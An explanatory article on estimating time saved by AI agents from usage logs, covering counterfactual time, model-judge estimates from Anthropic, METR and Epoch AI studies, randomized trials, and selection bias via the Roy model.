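# Measuring productivity gains from AI agents with usage logs

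## What do usage logs show, and what do they leave out?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A coding agent, for example, can search a company's code, edit files, run tests and return a finished change. Agents record this work in detailed usage logs, which AI companies, employers and academic researchers now analyse to estimate how much time the agents save. Cost is one reason to use logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried the method because experiments in which people work without AI were becoming more expensive to run. Logs are a by-product of ordinary work, and they record tasks that people chose for themselves.

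In a hypothetical small task, a developer opens a coding agent at 10:00 a.m., pastes in an error report and asks for a fix. The agent reads four files, finds a mistake in how the program handles dates, changes eleven lines and runs the tests. The developer points out a case it missed. The agent corrects that too, the tests pass, and at 10:20 the developer accepts the change and moves on to something else.

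### What a log contains

This exchange is a session, one continuous piece of work with an agent, and its full text is the transcript. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The sessions have much the same structure, with messages from the person alternating with responses from the agent. The responses mix ordinary text with tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as to open a file, replace lines or run a command. The log keeps the result of each call, the time of each event and the amount of text the model processed. *SWE-chat* also links sessions to commits, the saved changes in a project's history, and marks whether the person or the agent wrote each line of code. For the bug fix, an analyst would have the error report, the four files, the eleven lines, the developer's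 correction and a timestamp for each.

Usage logs also contain feedback, rarely as a rating and usually in the person's next message, such as a developer's remark about a missed case. Some agents record whether the person accepted or rejected each edit, but an acceptance isn't always a person's decision. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, it can also come from a configuration setting. Messages labeled "user" can be written by an agent too. METR points out that people with elaborate set-ups have one agent start others, and the machine-written instructions can look just like typed ones in a transcript.

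What counts as a session depends partly on the software. Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, defines a session as a saved conversation that belongs to a project folder. A developer can reopen the conversation the next day or branch it. Branching copies the conversation so far into a new session, so adding up all the transcripts could count the same minutes twice. On GitHub's cloud platform, a session is a single run of the agent, and one task can take several runs, according to *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), whose dataset holds 363,624 tasks and 635,886 sessions. If a colleague reviews the date fix that afternoon, asks for a change and sends the agent back to work, GitHub would have two sessions, while Claude Code would have one if the developer reopened the conversation. Analysts need to make the units match before comparing minutes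 per session from the two sources.

### Who holds the logs

The companies that run the models hold the most usage logs. Anthropic drew on 100,000 conversations from its Claude chat service for a single analysis. Outsiders seldom see such logs. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations with a coding agent but, as Richards and colleagues note, published only aggregate figures, not the logs. The public datasets come from open repositories, so they leave out nearly everything that companies do in private.

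Employers have less detailed logs. Anthropic lets a firm export events from its developers' use of Claude Code, which record sessions started, lines added and removed, commits, money spent, and edits accepted or rejected. By default, the export leaves out the text of requests, so an employer may see how long a request was but not what it asked for. The full transcript is stored on the developer's own machine, and Claude Code deletes it after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. A firm that decides in December to study its staff's work in June may therefore find that the transcripts are gone.

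Engineering-analytics firms, which sell managers software for tracking development teams, are a third kind of holder of usage logs. *How to Monitor Claude Code Usage Across Your Engineering Team*, a guide from one such firm, Jellyfish, describes what business customers already get from Claude Code's built-in dashboard, namely lines accepted, acceptance rates and daily active users. Anthropic's own dashboard guide lists similar figures under the heading of measuring productivity. That is a stretch, because a count of accepted lines doesn't measure how long the work took, much less how long the same lines would have taken by hand.

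### Productivity and the time nobody sees

Productivity is output per hour of work, and uplift is the factor or percentage by which AI raises it. Uplift in speed compares the time the same output takes with and without AI. Uplift in value also accounts for what the output is worth, which matters if people with agents end up doing different work. In the bug fix example, the output is one repaired program either way, so only the time can differ.

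T1 is the time the task takes with AI. If the developer gave the session full attention, T1 is 20 minutes. T0, the no-AI time, is how long the same developer would have needed for the same fix without the agent. The time savings factor is T0/T1, and the share of time saved is 1 − T1/T0. The log approximates T1 but does not record T0, so the same 20-minute session is consistent with every row below.

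| If the fix would have taken (T0) | Time savings factor (T0/T1) | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.75 | −33% (the agent cost time) |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 0% |
| 40 minutes | 2 | 50% |
| 100 minutes | 5 | 80% |
| 200 minutes | 10 | 90% |

When the percentage of time saved is already high, a small increase raises the speedup factor a lot. Going from 80% to 90% doubles it. Someone who works "80% faster", at 1.8 times the old speed, saves only 44% of the time. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimates a saving of about 80% on the tasks in its sample, which corresponds to a factor of 5 in the table.

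The developer can hardly find T0 by doing the fix again without the agent, because the developer now knows where the mistake is. The statistician Paul Holland gave this difficulty its standard name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) observes that any effect is a difference between two outcomes for the same unit, one under the treatment and one under the alternative, and that nobody can observe both. Flicking a light switch on and off to compare the results assumes that the light behaves the same from one minute to the next and that the first flick does not affect the second. A fourth-grader who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course can't go back and take the old one. The bug fix is more like the arithmetic course, and so is most work that involves finding something out.

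Economists and statisticians call the unseen outcome the counterfactual. For work that someone has already done with AI, T0 is always counterfactual. Researchers can't observe it, but they can estimate it by asking the developer, having a language model read the transcript, or looking at how long similar fixes took other people.

### What a claim of time saved has to supply

Anyone who says that an agent saved time owes the reader three things, and a log on its own provides none of them completely.

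1. A counterfactual: how long the work would have taken without AI.
2. A full count of human time, including the hours that fall outside the session.
3. A statement of which work the figure covers.

The human time recorded in usage logs can leave out work done before and after a session with the agent. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a "stopwatch view", which takes time saved from the clock, with a "ledger view", which compares two whole workflows, each followed until somebody uses the result. Some of the time that seems to be saved has only moved from writing to checking, or from the developer to whoever finds the mistake. In the bug-fix example, the developer spends 15 minutes reproducing the error and 20 minutes working with the agent. A colleague then spends 10 minutes reviewing the change, and somebody later loses 30 minutes to a time zone that the fix got wrong, for a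 total of 75 minutes. Writing the fix by hand would have taken 100 minutes, or 125 with the same reproduction and review and no later error. The factor of 5 from the table therefore shrinks to about 1.7, and the saving falls from 80% to 40%.

Usage logs record almost none of the work people do outside a session. Baumann and colleagues warn that the session times in their data leave out any coding users did before or after. Anthropic also cautions that its conversation data don't show the checking and polishing users do later.

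Logs can also overstate the time a developer spent. If the agent ran by itself for 12 of the 20 minutes while the developer answered email, the developer's active human time (directing, reading and checking) was 8 minutes, and with T0 at 100 minutes the factor for the session is 12.5. Timestamps alone don't show whether the person was reading closely or away from the desk during a gap. Anthropic's employer export tries to correct for this with an "active time" counter that drops idle periods and separates the user's typing and reading from the agent's running time, but it covers only what happens inside the tool.

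It also matters which work the figure covers. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to measure the estimand. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods article, advises stating that quantity before choosing any statistical model, in terms that make sense without one. "The time saved by AI" is too vague, because it could mean the saving on this bug, on all the bugs the developer gives to the agent, or on the developer's whole job, and these can differ greatly. If the date fix was the only thing the agent did in an eight-hour day, and it really did save 80 minutes, then the day's work took 480 minutes instead of 560, which is a speedup of less than 1.2 for the day, compared with 5 for the task.

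The quantity being estimated also depends on how tasks are averaged. Suppose the same developer used the agent to write a short status note, which took 20 minutes instead of the 10 it would have taken by hand. The note took twice as long with AI and the bug fix took a fifth as long, so the plain average of the two ratios is 1.1, meaning tasks took 10% longer with AI. But total time fell from 110 minutes to 40, a saving of 64%. Lijo shows that such summaries can disagree even about whether a tool helps, and prefers comparing totals because that answers the question a manager would ask. This seems right for measuring hours saved across a team, because long tasks use up more of the day and so count for more.

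### What a randomized trial adds

The best-established way to address the missing counterfactual is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who, or which task, gets AI. Suppose a team has 200 bug reports and flips a coin for each one to decide whether the developer may use an agent. Each bug is fixed only once, so the T0 of any AI-assisted fix remains unknown. But because only chance separates the two groups, the average time in the no-AI group is a fair estimate of what the AI group would have averaged without AI. In Holland's terms, the researcher cannot observe the effect for one unit and instead estimates the average effect over a population. Randomization helps only with the counterfactual. A trial that stops timing when the developer submits the fix will miss Thursday's half-hour, just as a log does, and a trial on bug reports provides little evidence about status notes.

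A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind, together with assumptions the researcher is prepared to state, would settle its value. A randomized trial identifies the average time saved, but usage logs alone do not. A million logged sessions would give a very precise average for T1, the time with AI, but no more information than one session about the average T0, the time without it. Every estimate of time saved from logs therefore needs an outside assumption, for instance that a model's guess at T0 is right on average. In a trial, random assignment takes the place of that assumption. Even then, as Lijo explains, a trial that does each task once identifies averages and only limits the possible answers to other questions, such as how often the tool helped. Suppose half the bugs in the no-AI group take 30 minutes and half take 60, while in the AI group half take 20 and half take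 50. The average saving is 10 minutes. The trial's data would be the same whether the agent cut every 30-minute bug to 20 minutes and every 60-minute bug to 50, or cut the 60-minute bugs to 20 and lengthened the 30-minute bugs to 50. In the first case it helped every time, and in the second it did harm on half the bugs.

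## How do researchers turn logs into hours saved?

Most published estimates take the no-AI time, T0, from a model judge, a language model that reads the record of finished work and estimates how long a person would have needed to do it unaided. For the date-handling bug, an analyst would give the judge the transcript. If the judge estimated 90 minutes, the analyst would divide that by the session's 20 minutes to get a time savings factor of 4.5.

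The arithmetic is easy, so the estimate of hours saved depends almost entirely on the instructions to the judge. An unaided developer fixing the date bug would probably spend most of the time finding the mistake and very little changing the eleven lines. The judge might estimate T0 at 30 minutes if told to imagine an engineer who already knows the program, and at three hours if told to imagine a newcomer. Both estimates could be right for the person described, but the developer who actually fixed the bug may resemble neither. Researchers also have to decide whether failed attempts count, how much of the record the judge sees, and where T1 comes from.

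### Claude's estimates for 100,000 chats

Later work builds on the Anthropic study that Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory published in November 2025, which put the saving at about 80%. They sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and had Claude estimate both T0 and T1 for each. For T0, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, tools and background information would need to do what Claude had done. For T1, it estimated how many minutes the user had spent, based on the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic reading and typing speeds, and time for thinking and checking. Time spent outside the conversation, such as running code, counted only if it bore directly on the task. For each estimate, Claude wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then a single number.

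An automated system used O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, to sort the conversations by task. It then took the median estimate for each task. The system reports results only for groups of conversations, which protects users' privacy but prevents readers from checking any single estimate against its conversation.

Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI. The 80% saving is also an average, and most kinds of task had savings between 50% and 95%. Savings ranged from near the bottom at 20% for checking diagnostic images, probably because experts already do this quickly, to near the top at 95% for compiling information from reports. In the most extreme example, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum development that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI, nearly 25 times as long. Task length also varied, from 2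 hours for management work to about half an hour or less for food preparation, repair and transport.

The average task would take a professional 84 minutes without AI (T0) and takes the user about 17 minutes with it (T1), a saving of 80%. If the user spent twice that long, or the professional would have needed only 42 minutes, the saving is 60%. If both are true, it is about 20%. People often misjudge task lengths by a factor of two, so the headline figure needs evidence for both times.

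Tamkin and McCrory tested only T0. They first checked whether the wording of the prompt mattered, using 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The versions described the imaginary worker differently, for example as an "employee with appropriate skills" or a "skilled professional". The log-scale correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly. A log scale compares proportions, so mistaking 10 minutes for 20 minutes counts as much as mistaking 10 hours for 20 hours.

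The second check compared estimates with real times. Software teams often track their work in JIRA, where each ticket describes one job, and some open-source projects had recorded both the developer's advance estimate and the time the job took. On 1,000 such tickets, the log correlation with the actual times was 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates and 0.67 for the developers' estimates. Squaring these figures shows that Claude's estimates accounted for about 21% of the variation in log times and the developers' for about 45%. The gap was smaller when only the ranking of the tickets counted (0.44 against 0.50). Adding ten solved examples to the prompt raised Claude's log correlation slightly, to 0.48, but made its ranking worse.

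Tamkin and McCrory's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for the ranking but generous for the log measure, on which the developers did about twice as well. The developers had more information, since they knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took, while Claude had only a title and a description.

Claude also overestimated the time short jobs take and underestimated long ones, with overestimates more common overall. Some of this is expected, because the best guess is near the average when a judge has only a title and a paragraph to go on. If a fix that takes 20 minutes by hand is estimated at 60, a 20-minute session that saved nothing seems to have tripled the developer's speed, while the savings on a two-week project are understated. Samples with many short tasks, which probably include chat logs, will show savings that are too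 large. These errors also probably make the differences between occupations look smaller than they are.

The JIRA result doesn't directly apply to the chats, though. For the tickets, Tamkin and McCrory used a different prompt, asking for a number with no reasoning, and Claude saw a description of each job rather than the finished work. Seeing the finished work could push an estimate either way, since Claude might underrate the difficulty of finding an answer that is already on the page, or overrate the work because the reply is long. The tickets also all concerned software, while the chats included legal work and menu planning.

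Tamkin and McCrory recommend using the estimates mainly to compare tasks and track changes over time, although they also extrapolate from them to US economic growth.

### Measured time from METR's transcripts

In February 2026, Amy Deng at METR used timestamps to measure T1, the time people spent working with AI, and used the judge only to estimate T0, the time the work would have taken without it. She analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January. She divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person had typed a message in it. Each window counted once, even if the person was working with several agents.

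The windows can overstate or understate active human time. If the developer with the date bug typed messages at 10:00 and 10:13, the method would record two 10-minute windows, even if the developer spent 12 of those 20 minutes on email. If someone sent a single message at 10:01 and then read the agent's output closely for half an hour, the method would record only 10 minutes.

Coding transcripts are long, so one model, GPT-4o, first condensed the agent's side of each exchange and kept the code changes. A second, GPT-5, then estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full context would need to produce the net successful output of the session. "Net" does a lot of work here, because Deng's prompt excludes much of what a transcript contains:

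- Work that the user rejected counts as zero, and so does a request that the user dropped in favor of another.
- Setting up the agents counts as zero, because an engineer working by hand would have no agents to set up.
- Summaries or explanations of code from the same session don't count, since someone who wrote the code would not need them.
- If the agent introduces a trivial bug and then repairs it, only the final code counts.
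- A long design document counts for the time it takes to arrive at the design and not for the time it would take to write all of it out.

For the date fix, the judge would estimate the time for the finished repair, including the case the developer pointed out, and add nothing for the agent's incomplete first attempt. Tamkin and McCrory's prompt had no rule about failure. This could matter a good deal, because when Anthropic (2026) later had Claude assess a million chats, it rated only 67% of them successful.

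Deng's judge had to infer success from the conversation. It took "looks good" as a sign of success and "try again" as a sign of failure. It also counted the work as successful if the user moved to a new subject without complaint, which favors the agent. Deng found that the judge tended to count work as successful even when the user had quit without comment.

For each person and day, Deng divided the judge's total by the time in the windows.

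| Staff member | Time savings factor | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Active days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 26 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 19 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 18 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 11 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 20 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 20 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 11 |

Deng gives the overall range as roughly 1.5 to 13, which is wider than the table because it allows for variation from day to day. In the top row, a factor of 11.6 on 11.3 hours comes to about 130 hours of unassisted work per day, or more than a year and a half of full-time work over 26 days. Nobody would have spent that long doing this work by hand. The figure is the time it would take to reproduce the output without an agent, and much of that output exists only because an agent made it quick to produce.

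Factors for single sessions could be even more extreme. In one session, staff member A sent two messages asking for an evaluation of 23 software tools against a specification, and the judge estimated the work at 785 minutes, 196 times the human time. Such sessions don't explain A's high average, because A's mean and median factors per transcript were close.

To check the judge, Deng collected 34 human estimates of T0. Four staff members estimated T0 for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person estimated it for another 8 using only the code changes and issue descriptions. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger misses, and the log correlation was 0.83.

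Deng compares METR's correlation of 0.83 favorably with those from the JIRA study, 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for developers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the JIRA estimates were checked against recorded times. Nobody had done the METR tasks without AI, so 0.83 measures how well a model's guess agrees with a person's guess. A high correlation is also easier to get when tasks range from ten minutes to two days than when they all take about an hour.

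In another check, on one staff member's committed code, the number of lines changed per day accounted for about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates. This is mild support at best, since the judge's input included those same code changes.

In most of the 34 cases, the judge's figure was higher than the human one. Deng also asked several staff members at the end of a day's work how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. Every answer was below the judge's central estimate for that person, and most were below the bottom of its 90% confidence interval. One likely reason is that people tend to do work they specialise in. If METR's expert on a piece of code can fix it in an hour and an ordinary experienced engineer needs two, the judge's figure of two hours is double the right one for the expert.

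Self-estimates are poor evidence of the true speedup because the staff, like the judge, couldn't observe how long the work would have taken without AI. But the judge's estimates were higher than those of people who knew the work, both for single transcripts and for whole days. Deng therefore calls the time savings factor a "soft upper bound" on each person's real gain. The bound is soft because someone could exceed it, for instance by gaining even more from AI on work outside Claude Code, though Deng thinks this unlikely for these seven people. With errors of two to three times, Deng says the method can distinguish no speedup from a speedup of 10 or 100 times. It isn't precise enough to determine whether staff member C's factor is 5 or 3.

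### Hours of work in OpenAI's public code

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, applied Deng's approach without transcripts. OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository, where anyone can see the pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that maintainers review and then merge into the code. Epoch AI collected 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. About 500 accounts contributed, but Epoch AI focused its analysis on the 41 people with official permission to change the repository.

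Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) acted as judges. Each read a pull request's title, description and commit messages, the number of lines changed in each file and a sample of the changed code. It then estimated the hours one experienced engineer would need to produce exactly that change, working alone with an ordinary editor, a compiler, documentation and a web browser. The prompt includes an instruction not to rely on line counts, since renaming something in 500 places is quick and a 60-line change to delicate logic can take a day. The estimates exclude meetings and waiting for review, and they assume that the engineer already knows the code.

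Epoch AI took the middle of the three estimates, divided the hours evenly over the days on which the contributor made commits, and added up each person's hours for each calendar day. It calls the result a contributor-day. This design has no T1 because public code doesn't show how long anyone worked, so Epoch AI compares each contributor-day with the length of a day. If a contributor-day holds more than 24 hours of unassisted work, a skilled engineer could not have done it by hand in one day.

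| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI's main result is a rise from 2% to 8% of contributor-days in a year. The 2% is a weak baseline because it represents only two of 101 contributor-days. Larger samples from late 2025 give a better baseline of about 1%, and the jump came in early 2026. Epoch AI's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat every contributor-day as independent, even though the 41 people in the group each appear many times. Still, the change from 6 days out of 578 to 69 out of 844 is too large to attribute to chance.

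The split into days is less reliable. If somebody worked on a change privately for a week and committed it all on Friday, a normal week of work by hand would be counted as Friday's work and look like a 40-hour day. Epoch AI has no record of actual working days to check this against. It removed the six pull requests that brought in code written elsewhere or restored deleted code, because the judges would have counted that code as new work. Removing them did not change the trend.

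Epoch AI also cannot rely on Deng's validation, as it acknowledges, because Deng's judge read the requests, corrections and rejections in a transcript, whereas Epoch AI's judges saw only the finished change. A one-line fix looks the same whether the fault took two days or two minutes to find.

Estimates of time saved can also be too high, because AI often writes more code than a person would have bothered to write, and the judges have to count the time a person would need for all of it. Epoch AI notes that engineers would build less or build differently without AI. It therefore presents its numbers as an upper bound on time saved, and as suggestive evidence of a growing speedup rather than proof that AI caused it.

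### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

The estimates from Epoch AI's three judge models largely matched on which pull requests were large and which were small, with log correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But on the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so at least one model must be far off on a typical pull request, and all three could be.

A correlation establishes little, as a hypothetical example shows. Three tasks would actually take 15, 60 and 240 minutes by hand, and each takes 15 minutes with AI.

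| | Short task | Medium task | Long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| True no-AI time | 15 min | 60 min | 240 min |
| Judge A | 60 min | 120 min | 240 min |
| Judge B | 90 min | 180 min | 360 min |
| True time savings factor | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Factor from judge A | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Factor from judge B | 6 | 12 | 24 |

The two judges' estimates have a log correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the truth, but on a task where AI saved nothing, judge A finds a fourfold speedup and judge B a sixfold one. Log correlation doesn't change when a judge multiplies every estimate by a constant or compresses them evenly on the log scale. Agreement between judges shows that the estimates are not random, and comparing judges would expose one that interprets a task very differently from the others. It won't reveal mistakes that all the judges share. Some shared mistakes are likely, because the judges work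 from the same incomplete record and their estimates of how long software projects take probably draw on much the same writing.

Comparing different wordings of one prompt is an even weaker test, because the same model answers all of them. Wording can also make the estimates larger or smaller without changing their ranking. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting how long tasks take people, includes a time-estimation prompt for software problems. The prompt gives reference ranges, such as 15 to 60 minutes for a task needing some investigation, and has the judge lean slightly toward the higher figure when unsure. That instruction raises the average, but if it raised every estimate by a fifth, the correlation with any other prompt would stay the same. The engineer in the *BRIDGE* prompt is moderately familiar with the code, while the one in Deng's has full context. That difference could easily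 account for a large part of T0 on a small bug.

Epoch AI tested its own method on 20 randomly chosen pull requests. Letting the judges reason at length changed the median estimate by about 10%, and giving them the complete code change and tools for reading files made no further difference to the typical estimate. The simpler set-up therefore seems to lose little compared with the more elaborate one, but the tests don't show that either is close to the hours a person would have needed.

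Checking the accuracy of time estimates requires timed tasks that people did without AI. The JIRA tickets are one such set, and METR has since used another. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, outside research groups ran their own analyses of aggregated Claude usage data, and METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The estimates correlated with the real times. This is the right kind of comparison, but the correlation would be the same if every estimate were doubled. To correct estimates that are consistently too long or too short, researchers would also need the typical ratio of estimated to actual time, calculated separately for short and long tasks.

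### Trends, prices and a method without a judge

Most of these researchers trust the method more for comparisons than for absolute amounts. If a judge's estimates are twice the true value both this year and next, the ratio between the two years is still right. Anthropic has since used the method mainly for comparisons, in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

The January 2026 edition shows why absolute estimates of task time need care. Anthropic used nearly the same time-estimation prompts as Tamkin and McCrory on a million Claude.ai conversations from a week in November 2025. The conversations averaged about 15 minutes of human time and an estimated 3.1 hours without AI, more than twice the 1.4 hours in the earlier study, although both samples came from the same service in the same autumn. Much of the gap probably comes from different ways of summarizing the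 estimates. Tamkin and McCrory took the median for each kind of task, which reduces the effect of a few very long jobs, while the later figure seems to be a plain average over conversations.

That edition also reports speedups of about 9 times for chats whose prompts require a high-school education to understand and 12 times for those that require a college education. Anthropic claims "directional accuracy" for its measures, meaning that a higher estimate indicates a bigger task, but warns against treating any of them as exact. The difference between the two speedups is therefore more reliable than either number, though it still depends on the judge making similar errors on simple and sophisticated requests.

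Anthropic (2026) repeated the measurement in February, in a report subtitled *Learning curves*. The estimated no-AI time per chat had fallen by about 2 minutes from 3.1 hours, or around 1%. With a million conversations in each sample, the drop is statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for sampling error, not for errors by the judge. Usage had also changed in three months. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations to 12%, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and new users were asking about sports and product comparisons. Changes in what people ask can produce a trend in estimated task length on their own.

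Measuring a trend also requires the judge's error to stay the same, but the error can change when a lab replaces its model. Anthropic's classifier moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between two editions of the index, though the company reports that such switches usually have modest effects. The error can also change with the length of the jobs if the judge pulls its estimates toward the middle. If people start giving agents four-hour jobs instead of one-hour jobs, its estimates might rise from 1.5 hours to 3, making a fourfold increase look like a doubling.

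In Epoch AI's Codex data, the speed of the trend depends on how accurate the judges' estimates are. Taken at face value, the estimates show an eightfold rise in the share of days with 24 hours of work between late 2025 and the spring. If the estimates were all half the true figure, the days estimated at 12 hours would be the ones that really held 24, and the share would have risen from 7% to 25%, a bit more than tripling. The share rises either way, so the study can support the direction of the trend but not its speed.

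Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates the price of work instead of the hours it takes. For about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, a model estimated what each piece of work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using a public set of real job postings as a guide. The average estimated price rose by 27% over the period, with increases of about a third or more for fixing, building and operating software. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them to compare tasks over time, not as dollar amounts. Prices can be calibrated against real postings, but the model still has to infer them from transcripts, and a posting shows what a client offered, which may not reflect the hours a freelancer worked.

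The newest reports focus even less on hours saved. The Economic Index edition covering spring 2026 has no new estimate of time saved. Instead, Anthropic classifies what each conversation produced, measures how much text the model processed, and links usage to a survey of about 9,700 users, 86% of whom said AI had made them faster. Anthropic explains that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use Claude now that agents work for hours. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), published in November, analyses 207,000 research sessions and uses scenarios to discuss faster research.

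METR (2026) has also tried to do without the judge, in a July note on Anthropic's own researchers. It starts from a count, an average eightfold increase in the code they produced, and works back to the overall speedup with an economic model. Suppose research combines coding with other work, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and σ the ease with which extra coding can replace other work. If researchers divide their time optimally, the overall uplift U and the growth in code M are

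U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Growth in code output differs from g because people change how much coding they do when it takes less time. When σ is 1, the formulas reduce to U = M^β. If coding had taken a quarter of the researchers' time (β = 0.25), an eightfold rise in code (M = 8) would mean an uplift of about 1.7. σ is hard to know, but it barely matters here. The uplift is still about 1.7 when σ is 2, and it is 1.6 when σ is 0.5. METR notes that this stability is lucky, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when the growth in code is close to e² (about 7.4).

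The result is far below eightfold. The method doesn't require an estimate of how long any task would have taken by hand, but it does require a value for β, and it assumes that the count of code accurately measures output. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, M is too large and so is the estimated uplift.

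## How does the choice of tasks and users distort the estimate?

Even if a model judge made no mistakes and got every no-AI time right, the average saving in a usage log would describe only the tasks people brought to an agent and the people who chose to use one. If those tasks or people differ from the ones an analyst wants to study, the estimate suffers from selection bias. With AI agents, the main worry is selection on gains, which happens when people use AI mostly where they expect it to help most.

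### A hundred invented tasks

In an invented example, a worker has 100 tasks that each take 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, 20 of them would take 15 minutes each, 30 would take 45 minutes, and 50 would take 75 minutes because the worker would have to write long explanations and then fix the agent's mistakes. The worker can tell these groups apart and uses the agent only on the 20 tasks where it saves the most time.

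The log of those 20 tasks holds 300 minutes of sessions. The tasks would have taken 1,200 minutes by hand, so an analyst with a perfect judge reports a saving of 75%. The other 80 tasks still take an hour each, so the worker's total falls only from 6,000 minutes to 5,100, a saving of 15%. If the worker had used the agent on all 100 tasks, the total would have been 300 + 1,350 + 3,750 = 5,400 minutes, a saving of 10%.

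All three percentages are correct, but each is the value of a different estimand.

- The 75% is the average saving on the tasks that went to AI. Economists call this the effect of treatment on the treated. It answers the question of how much time the agent saved on the work it did.
- The 15% is the effect of access. It tells an employer how much less time the whole job takes because the worker has the agent and can decide when to use it.
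- The 10% is the average treatment effect, the saving if every task went to the agent. A manager thinking of making the agent compulsory would want this number. A trial would also find it if a coin flip decided which tasks got the agent and the worker went along with the coin.

How far the log's figure lies from the others depends on the worker's habits.

| Tasks the worker gives to the agent | Saving in the log | Saving across all 100 tasks |
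|---|---|---|
| The best 20 | 75% | 15% |
| The best 50 | 45% | 22.5% |
| 20 picked at random | 10% | 2% |
| All 100 | 10% | 10% |

A worker who moves from the best 20 tasks to the best 50 saves 50% more time in total, but the average saving in the log drops from 75% to 45%. A company that tracked only the log would conclude that the tool was getting worse. The log of the worker who picks tasks at random matches the average treatment effect of 10%, so the whole gap between 75% and 10% comes from the first worker's skill at choosing tasks.

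To get from 75% to 15%, an analyst multiplies by the 20 tasks' share of the job, which was a fifth. An AI company's log doesn't contain that share, because the other 80 tasks never reach the agent. Even an employer who knows how people spend their days can get the share wrong by measuring it after the agent arrived, when the 20 tasks took up only 6% of the worker's time, down from 20%.

In an example from Amy Deng's note for METR, a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent, at a time savings factor of 4, and four hours in meetings. Without AI the same output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the overall factor is 2.5. But if coding had filled half of the researcher's eight-hour day before the agent arrived, those four hours would shrink to one, the day would shrink to five hours, and the overall factor would be 1.6. Coding takes half the day and becomes four times faster in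 both cases, but the first measures that half with the agent and the second without it.

### The Roy model

The economics of such choices goes back to a 1951 article by A. D. Roy about workers who choose between hunting and fishing. Each worker has some skill at both trades, can practice only one, and picks the one that pays better. The fishermen are therefore people for whom fishing pays relatively well, and their earnings are a poor guide to what a hunter would earn by fishing. Roy's article corrected a common presumption among economists of the time, which *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* (Hotz, 2011) describes. They had taken the difference between the average earnings of hunters and fishermen to be what a person would gain by switching.

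The two trades can stand for doing a task with the agent and doing it without. A worker uses the agent when the time it saves, T0 − T1, is greater than some threshold c, which reflects the effort of using it, such as writing the request and explaining the background. The log then contains only tasks above this threshold, so their average time saved is at least as high as the average across all tasks.

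Hotz's notes, which apply the model to migration, also contain the algebra for the size of the gap. If the savings across all tasks follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average saving among the chosen tasks is

μ + σ·λ(z), with z = (c − μ)/σ and λ(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies above z. Take hour-long tasks on which the agent would save 6 minutes on average, and let c be zero. If the savings have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the tasks in the log show an average saving of about 11 minutes. If the standard deviation is 20 minutes, the logged average is about 18, although the agent is no better on average. If, with that larger standard deviation, the worker uses the agent only when it would save at least 10 minutes, the logged average rises to about 25 minutes,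 although the worker now saves less time in total. A tool that is inconvenient to start can therefore show larger average savings in its logs than one that is easy to start.

Selection of this kind can make a weak treatment look strong. *Roy Models of Policy* (Heckman, Urzua and Vytlacil, 2021) gives an example in which the average person would gain 0.2 units from a treatment. Those who choose it gain 2.67 on average, and those who decline it would have lost 0.63. Someone indifferent between choosing and declining it would gain 1.5, which equals the treatment's cost. For AI, this means that the next task someone hands over will probably save less than the tasks already in the log do on average.

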